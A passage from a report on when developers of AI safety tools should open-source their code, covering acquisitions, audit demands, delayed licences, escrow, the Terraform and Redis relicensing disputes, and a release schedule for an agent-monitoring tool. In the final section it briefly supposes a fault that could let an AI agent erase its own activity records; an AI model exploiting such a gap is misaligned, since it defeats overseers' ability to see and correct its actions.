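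Some buyers mainly want expertise. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. Much of the software it works on is already public, so its value to a buyer must lie largely in its staff's skills. The Information could not learn the size of the possible deal.

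These sales show that both open and closed firms can attract buyers, but they are a biased sample for judging which does better. They leave out start-ups that shut down, such as the one behind OpenHunterAI, and successful ones that refused to sell. Suppose investors fund 100 start-ups with open code and 100 with closed code. Ten of the open ones and 20 of the closed ones later sell, for an average of $60 million each, and the others earn nothing. Someone who looked only at the sales would conclude that openness made no difference to the price, but the average across all the start-ups would be $6 million for open ones and $12 million for closed ones.

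The bias could also run the other way, if open code helped more start-ups survive long enough to sell. To find out, researchers would have to follow every safety start-up founded in the same period, including the failures, and learn the price of each sale. Companies often keep prices secret, especially for small sales, so even with a complete list of deals, the known prices would probably skew high.

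Openness is also seldom the only difference between two firms. Promptfoo had well-known investors and started early in a fast-growing market, and either could explain part of its value. Developers who expect to sell services may also be more willing to open their code.

### Asking for audits instead of money

Besides getting more money, a developer can use its leverage to change how the other party behaves. For example, the small company might let an AI company use its gateway on condition that outsiders audit the AI company's agents every year.

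A small company that has released its gateway's code could not require audits through an open-source licence, even a copyleft one. It would have to attach the requirement to something it still controlled, such as a hosted service, a commercial licence or its private test data. The AI company would then weigh the audits against using another gateway or building its own. Since several gateways are free, it would probably refuse the audits.

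A threat to withhold the gateway also works against the small company's purpose. If the AI company does not give in and the small company carries out the threat, the agents run without the gateway and the people it would have protected are worse off. An AI company that knows this may doubt that a developer who cares about safety would follow through. The threat would be more credible if the AI company could not launch a product without the gateway, because withholding it would then delay the agents instead of making them less safe.

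Audits are harder to secure than a payment. A buyer can pay in full on the day of the sale, but it has to keep accepting audits for years. Once the buyer can maintain the code itself, the small company has little left to withdraw if the audits stop. The small company could sue for breach of contract, but with four engineers it would struggle to pay for a long case against an AI company.

None of the sales and releases described here includes a documented agreement by an AI company to accept audits in return for a safety tool, though a confidential contract or a less prominent deal could contain one. The promises about Promptfoo come closest, because they concern what OpenAI will do with the program after buying it. The founders may have demanded these promises, or OpenAI may have wanted the same thing anyway. Either way, they cover only the tool and don't restrict how OpenAI treats its models.

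OpenAI has leverage over how security researchers use its models because they want those models and it can refuse to serve them. Users of Codex Security need approval through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme for some sensitive requests. The most specialised security work, such as testing whether an attack succeeds, requires separate approval. A small developer of safety tools rarely has anything that an AI company needs as much.

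AI companies have accepted outside scrutiny for reasons other than obtaining a tool. OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors cover disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication, and Anthropic has an arrangement with METR. Neither company has described this access as given in exchange for a tool. The assessors bring skill and a reputation for independence, and they can refuse to endorse a favourable conclusion. Publishing tools that other researchers come to rely on can earn a developer that kind of reputation, so an early release might strengthen its influence over how AI companies behave, even though it lowers the price of its code.

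That influence may be hard to combine with a sale. Goodfire, a start-up that studies why AI models behave as they do, is one of OpenAI's assessors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand security breaches caused by the company's AI. A possible price of more than $5 billion suggests that Goodfire had a great deal of leverage over price. But readers of its assessments will want to know whether a purchase is still possible, since a firm that hopes to be bought has a reason not to offend the buyer.

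## Choosing a release date and making it believable

The small company could hold its code back for now and promise to open it in a year, hoping to keep both trust and leverage. The promise would give users a reason to adopt the gateway today, and the delay would give the company a year to find a buyer. But the company will have less incentive to open the code when the year is up. By then, customers will have written hundreds of rules in the gateway's format, so they cannot easily leave, and opening the code would help rivals compete for them. Breaking the promise would damage the company's reputation, but a company short of money may accept that.

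The company behind Redis, a database that many websites use to fetch data quickly, broke such a promise. In August 2018 it put some add-ons under a more restrictive licence, and some people took this to mean that the database itself was no longer open source. Redis (2018) replied that the database's licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD" (BSD is a permissive licence much like MIT). Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote much the same on his blog, antirez. In March 2024 the company, under a new chief executive who had not made the promise, dropped the BSD licence for all new versions. Users could complain, but they could not enforce a promise made in a blog post.

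### Who can enforce a promise

A promise is more believable if someone other than the developer can carry it out.

| Commitment | What triggers the release | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap statement | The developer's own decision | Usually nobody | The developer may change its mind |
| Source escrow | A date or event named in a contract | Whoever signed the contract | Other users depend on the signatories |
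| Dated licence | A date | Anyone with a copy of the code | It covers only versions already published |
| Transfer to a foundation | The transfer itself | The foundation | The foundation may lack money or maintainers |

*Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a study for the Open Source Initiative, looked at developers who planned to open their code later. Some said they would do so once they had funding or a suitable non-profit home, but not all of them did.

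Under source escrow, the developer deposits its code with a third party, who releases it if a stated event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Ordinary agreements give the code only to the customers who signed, but an agreement can also provide for public release. The developers of KDE, a free desktop for Linux, built it on a library called Qt and worried about depending on Qt's owner, Trolltech. According to Schoen and colleagues, a non-profit foundation got the right to release Qt under the BSD licence if Trolltech largely stopped developing it for more than a year. Later contracts also required Qt's owners to publish an open-source version within 12 months of any proprietary one.

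Qt has changed owners several times since then, and the contracts bound each new owner. The foundation never had to use its powers. The threat may have kept the owners publishing, but they also had a commercial reason to publish, because they sold licenses to firms that wanted to avoid Qt's copyleft terms.

A dated licence gives everyone who receives the code the right to use it on open-source terms from a stated date. The programmer Ronacher, who worked for years at a company that wrote one of these licences, points out that users don't have to rely on the owner still caring about the software by then. But a dated licence can't support a promise about code that is still secret, because nobody outside the company has a copy. The small company would need a contract for that, such as an escrow agreement with instructions to publish the code on a certain day.

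A transfer puts someone else in charge of the official version, as when Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs. Foster (2026) argues in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that a company can change a project's licence only if it controls the project's governance, so forks that start in a foundation are unlikely to be relicensed later. Companies can still restrict access in other ways. Foster gives the example of Linkerd, a networking program that belongs to a foundation. Its sponsor, Buoyant, put the ready-to-run stable versions behind a paywall and left the rest of the project open. A hospital without engineers to compile a safety tool could not use the source code alone, so a transfer should include the official builds.

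### How a restrictive licence becomes an open one

The database company MariaDB wrote the best-known delayed open-source licence, the Business Source License. Its text, in SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, but not use it in production (for real work). The developer can add a grant that allows some production use. The developer must also name a change date and a GPL-compatible open-source licence, which takes effect on that date or four years after the version's first publication, whichever is sooner.

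The grant of usage rights makes a large difference. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) allows production use except in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's own paid versions. Organisations may run the software for their own purposes, and free products do not count as competitors. Each version switches to the Mozilla Public License after four years.

Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, wanted standard terms in place of these individual grants, and published the Functional Source License in November 2023. SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License* bars only competing uses, meaning use in a commercial product or service that replaces the software, replaces something else the developer sells, or does much the same job. Each version of the software gains an irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence two years after its release. Another edition of the licence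 uses MIT instead. Sentry says it chose two years to give companies some protection from competitors while protecting users if the company "drops the ball".

For a safety tool, which uses the license forbids during the delay may matter more than how long the delay lasts. Under the Business Source License, a hospital would have to pay to use the gateway to control its real agents, unless the developer granted an exception. The Functional Source License would let the hospital use the gateway immediately and would only stop rivals from selling it.

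Both licences apply to each version separately, which causes a problem for security software. When a two-year-old gateway becomes open source, it still has every fault the company has fixed since, because the fixes are in newer versions that remain restricted. Developers can avoid this under the Business Source License because they choose the change date. The small company could give every version it publishes in 2027 the same change date, such as 1 January 2028, so the latest fixes would become open along with the oldest code.

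A dated licence also doesn't stop the developer from choosing a longer delay for later versions. MariaDB opened versions of its MaxScale program up to 2.4.2 after two years, and versions from 2.4.3 onward after four. It recommends four years for most software but suggests that an earlier date may encourage contributions to software that develops quickly.

### How common delayed release is

Schoen and colleagues trace the practice back to Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents. In the late 1990s, its author barred commercial redistribution of new versions, then released them under the GPL about a year later. The program's makers dropped the delay in 2006, after finding that customers paid to avoid copyleft and that the delay barely changed how much they would pay.

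The study lists 16 well-known projects that used the Business Source License, many of them databases. Eight set a delay of four years and four set three years, and 14 chose Apache 2.0 as the eventual licence. DragonflyDB states five years, although the licence's standard text would open its code after four. The list doesn't show how common the practice is, because Schoen and colleagues collected examples through a public call. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies moved from open-source to more restrictive licences between 2018 and 2024, very few among the millions of public projects. None of the 16 is a safety tool. Most of the licences in Agent Security Index's October count were Apache 2.0 or MIT, so delayed licences must be rare among safety tools too.

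Sentry helped pay for the study by Schoen and colleagues, who say it did not influence their work. They suspect that the benefits of openness shrink as the delay grows, and think delayed release suits fast-moving software best, because customers will pay for the newest features. Safety tools probably fit that description, since attackers keep changing their methods. But that also means a two-year-old version protects its users less well.

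### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform is a program that sets up servers and other cloud resources from written instructions. On 10 August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, announced that future versions of its products would move from the Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License. It complained that other vendors profited from its open-source work without contributing much. Those vendors could no longer use new releases, or even security fixes, in competing services.

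Opponents published a manifesto, supported by more than 100 companies, asking HashiCorp to reconsider. Willison (2023) quotes its complaint that the terms were vague and that every company using Terraform "has to wonder" whether HashiCorp would consider it a competitor. The opponents announced a fork on 25 August. According to Voss's *The Terms You Did Not Sign*, the Linux Foundation accepted the fork, by then called OpenTofu, on 20 September, and a version that could replace Terraform was available by January 2024.

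HashiCorp lost almost no contributors, because its own staff had always written nearly all of Terraform. Foster found that only two outsiders made five or more code changes in the year before the switch, and two in the year after. In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people at 11 organisations made at least that many, and none of them had previously contributed to Terraform. Over half the added code came from one company, Spacelift, which had its own business to protect because it sold services built around Terraform.

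HashiCorp's switch to a restrictive licence had no obvious benefit for revenue. In the nine months to October 2023, most of which came before the change, HashiCorp earned 21% more from licences and support than a year earlier. In the same months of 2024, that revenue grew by only 12%. These figures exclude its cloud services, and growth might have slowed even more under the old licence. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared HashiCorp with MongoDB, Elastic and Confluent, which had also adopted restrictive licences. Revenue kept rising in this small sample, but growth did not noticeably speed up after the changes. MongoDB's market value rose sharply, while HashiCorp's fell.

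The dispute did not put off IBM, which announced in April 2024 that it would buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion and completed the purchase in February 2025. Nobody outside the deal can tell whether the new licence raised or lowered the price. The first versions of Terraform under that licence will not become open source until the second half of 2027.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis (2024) announced on 20 March 2024 that, from version 7.4, users would have to choose between two source-available licences. One forbids selling Redis as a managed service, and the other allows it only if the seller publishes the source code of the entire service, including its management and backup software. Earlier versions stayed under the BSD licence, and the company said it would continue to supply critical security fixes for them for a limited time. Eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation launched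 a fork called Valkey.

Unlike HashiCorp, Redis depended heavily on outsiders. Foster found that 12 outsiders made 54% of the code changes in the year before the switch. Six employees made 28%, although their changes added more lines. In the six months after the switch, no outsider made five or more changes. In Valkey's first year, 52 people at 13 companies made five or more changes, and 22 of them had previously worked on Redis. By May 2025, Valkey had more than 700 contributors of all kinds, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*.

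Redis partly reversed its decision on 1 May 2025 by adding the AGPL as a third license option, starting with version 8. Its chief executive wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) that the earlier change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork. But he admitted that it had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community". Elastic had added the AGPL to its search engine in August 2024, three and a half years after it gave up Apache 2.0. For some users, the AGPL is not an adequate substitute for the earlier license. Redis had stopped using the AGPL for its own add-ons in 2018, partly because some large companies did not allow it.

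The loss of outside contributors is the clearest measured harm in either dispute. Broken trust was probably not the only cause, because many of those contributors worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, which sold services that the new terms restricted. They might have left even if Redis had made no promises. The effect on users is harder to measure. Foster's 2026 update reports that use of relicensed projects fell as some users switched to forks, especially forks hosted by a foundation, but it estimates use from GitHub stars and copies.

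### How safety tools differ from infrastructure

Voss argues that forks such as Valkey and OpenTofu worked because the original programs had narrow, stable and documented interfaces. Programs that used Redis could connect to Valkey without changes, and OpenTofu could read Terraform's files. A test framework or a gateway with a documented rule format might be just as easy to replace. A guardrail classifier would be harder to replace, because a new one could accept the same messages but block different ones, and a hospital would have to repeat its tests before relying on the replacement.

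These forks also had powerful supporters whose businesses depended on the software. The small company might have no customer who could pay for a fork, so the legal right to make one would protect its customers less than it protected Amazon. Its customers therefore have more reason to ask for a firm commitment before adopting the gateway.

On the other hand, the small company would have less to gain by breaking its promise. HashiCorp and Redis changed their terms after years of growth, when many customers relied on their programs, whereas a new gateway has few users and many free competitors. A reputation for keeping promises may also be worth more than the code. The Linux Foundation reported in November 2026 that commercial open-source companies ranked brand and trust, not code, as their top competitive advantage, though companies that have already given away their code are likely to think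 so.

The two kinds of software also differ in who is harmed when a developer restricts them. HashiCorp's restrictions on Terraform mainly hurt competitors and companies that had to consider switching, not outsiders such as a hospital's patients.

### A rule for when to publish

A developer should delay for another month only if the expected gain in bargaining exceeds the cost of lost adoption, lost correction and harm that the tool would have prevented. In symbols, it should wait only if

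q × D > A + C + U

where q is the chance that a buyer signs this month and D is the extra amount it would pay because the code is still private. A is the future profit lost because fewer people adopt the tool, C is the cost of faults that outsiders would have found sooner, and U is the harm to other people from a month without the tool.

The numbers in this example are invented. The small company is negotiating with a software firm that would pay $3 million more if the code is still private. The firm has a 10% chance of signing in any given month, so the expected gain from waiting a month is $300,000. The company expects that month's delay to lose it $60,000 in future profit from slower adoption and $40,000 from slower correction. Another 40 organisations would use the gateway if it were free and would otherwise have nothing comparable. Each has a 1% monthly risk of an incident that does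 $300,000 of harm, and the gateway would prevent half of these incidents, so U is $60,000. The total cost of waiting a month is $160,000, which is less than the expected gain, so the company should wait.

Now suppose the firm's engineers have read the published design and could rebuild the gateway in three weeks with coding agents. Rebuilding and testing it would cost the firm $100,000, plus $300,000 in lost sales in the meantime, so the firm would pay at most $400,000 extra for private code. The expected gain from waiting falls to $40,000, and the company should publish now.

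| Case | Expected gain from waiting a month | Cost of waiting a month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300,000 | $160,000 | Wait |
| The buyer can rebuild the gateway in three weeks | $40,000 | $160,000 | Publish |
| Talks stall, and the monthly chance of a sale falls to 3% | $90,000 | $160,000 | Publish |
| 200 organisations have nothing comparable | $300,000 | $400,000 | Publish |

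If 200 organisations need the gateway, the harm to outsiders is $300,000 a month. A company that considered only its own interests would still wait, because its costs are only $100,000. A funder that wanted the code published could offer to make up the difference of $200,000 a month.

U can also be negative if people would rely on a faulty gateway or if publication would help attackers more than defenders. In either case, waiting can be right even without a buyer.

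Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and a founder who wants to sell will tend to overestimate the chance of a sale. If that chance really were 10% a month, the company would have a 72% chance of selling within a year. After a year without a sale, it should suspect that its estimate was too high. It should also set a deadline for the release at the start, because otherwise it may keep finding reasons to wait.

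A believable final date reduces what a buyer will pay, because the buyer knows when the code will become free. If each month of private code is worth $250,000 to the buyer, it would pay $3 million extra with a year to go but only $750,000 with three months to go. At that point, the developer's expected gain from waiting another month would be $75,000, so it should publish before the deadline. The date weakens the developer's bargaining position, but it may win customers who would not have trusted a vague promise.

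### A schedule for a monitoring tool

Suppose the small company's next product is a monitoring tool that records what a hospital's AI agents do and alerts staff when one behaves unusually. The company could release it in four stages.

| Stage | Month | What the company does | What would justify a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | Publishes the architecture, the record format and the known gaps | A patent application that is nearly ready to file |
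| Outside review | 1–4 | Lets reviewers read and attack the code in confidence | Reviewers cannot yet run the tool |
| Code with a fixed date | 6 | Publishes the code under a licence that changes to Apache 2.0 in month 18 | A serious fault, or a sale that passes the timing rule |
| Independent stewardship | 18 | Transfers the official version to a foundation | No foundation has the people and money to maintain it |

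The design should come out early because comments are most useful before hospitals start storing records in the company's format. Filing a patent application first may take a few weeks. Wanting to attract a buyer wouldn't justify a longer delay, since a buyer needs to see the design too.

On the same day, the company could deposit its code with an escrow agent under a contract with its first hospital customers. The contract would require the agent to publish the code in month 6 and would bind any buyer of the company. Without the contract, the release date would only be a stated plan. The company would have to update the deposit as it improved the tool, and the hospitals would need to check that the deposited code worked.

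The reviewers should be free to publish their conclusions and to state what the company removed from their report. The company can reasonably wait to start the review until the tool runs on the reviewers' computers, because otherwise they would spend their time installing it. An unfavourable first report is not a good reason to delay the review or keep its results secret, though the reviewers might withhold the details of a fault until the company has fixed it.

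If the review finds a serious fault, such as one that could let an agent erase its own records, the company should fix it before publishing the code. To keep the company from using minor faults as an excuse for delay, the contract could allow a 60-day extension only if the reviewers agree that the fault is serious. It could allow one further extension of at most three months for talks with a named buyer. A broader exception for sales would make the hospitals' protection almost worthless, because a buyer could pay the company to keep the code secret for good.

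In month 6, the company could use the Business Source License with a grant that lets hospitals and researchers run the tool for free and bars only competing products. Every version it releases before month 18 would have the same change date, so the latest security fixes would become open too. Hospitals' lawyers would have to read the grant, which might slow adoption. If rivals could rebuild the tool in weeks, a year of restrictions would protect little, and the company should use Apache 2.0 from month 6.

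The Apache 2.0 licence takes effect in month 18 even if the company has not found a foundation, and neither the company nor a later owner can revoke it for versions released under it. The transfer can wait until a suitable foundation has at least two experienced maintainers from different organisations and enough money to pay for security fixes. Otherwise, the tool might lose the only people who understand it. The transfer should include the tool's name, its code repository and the system that produces the official builds, so that the company cannot later put the builds behind a paywall as Buoyant did with Linkerd.
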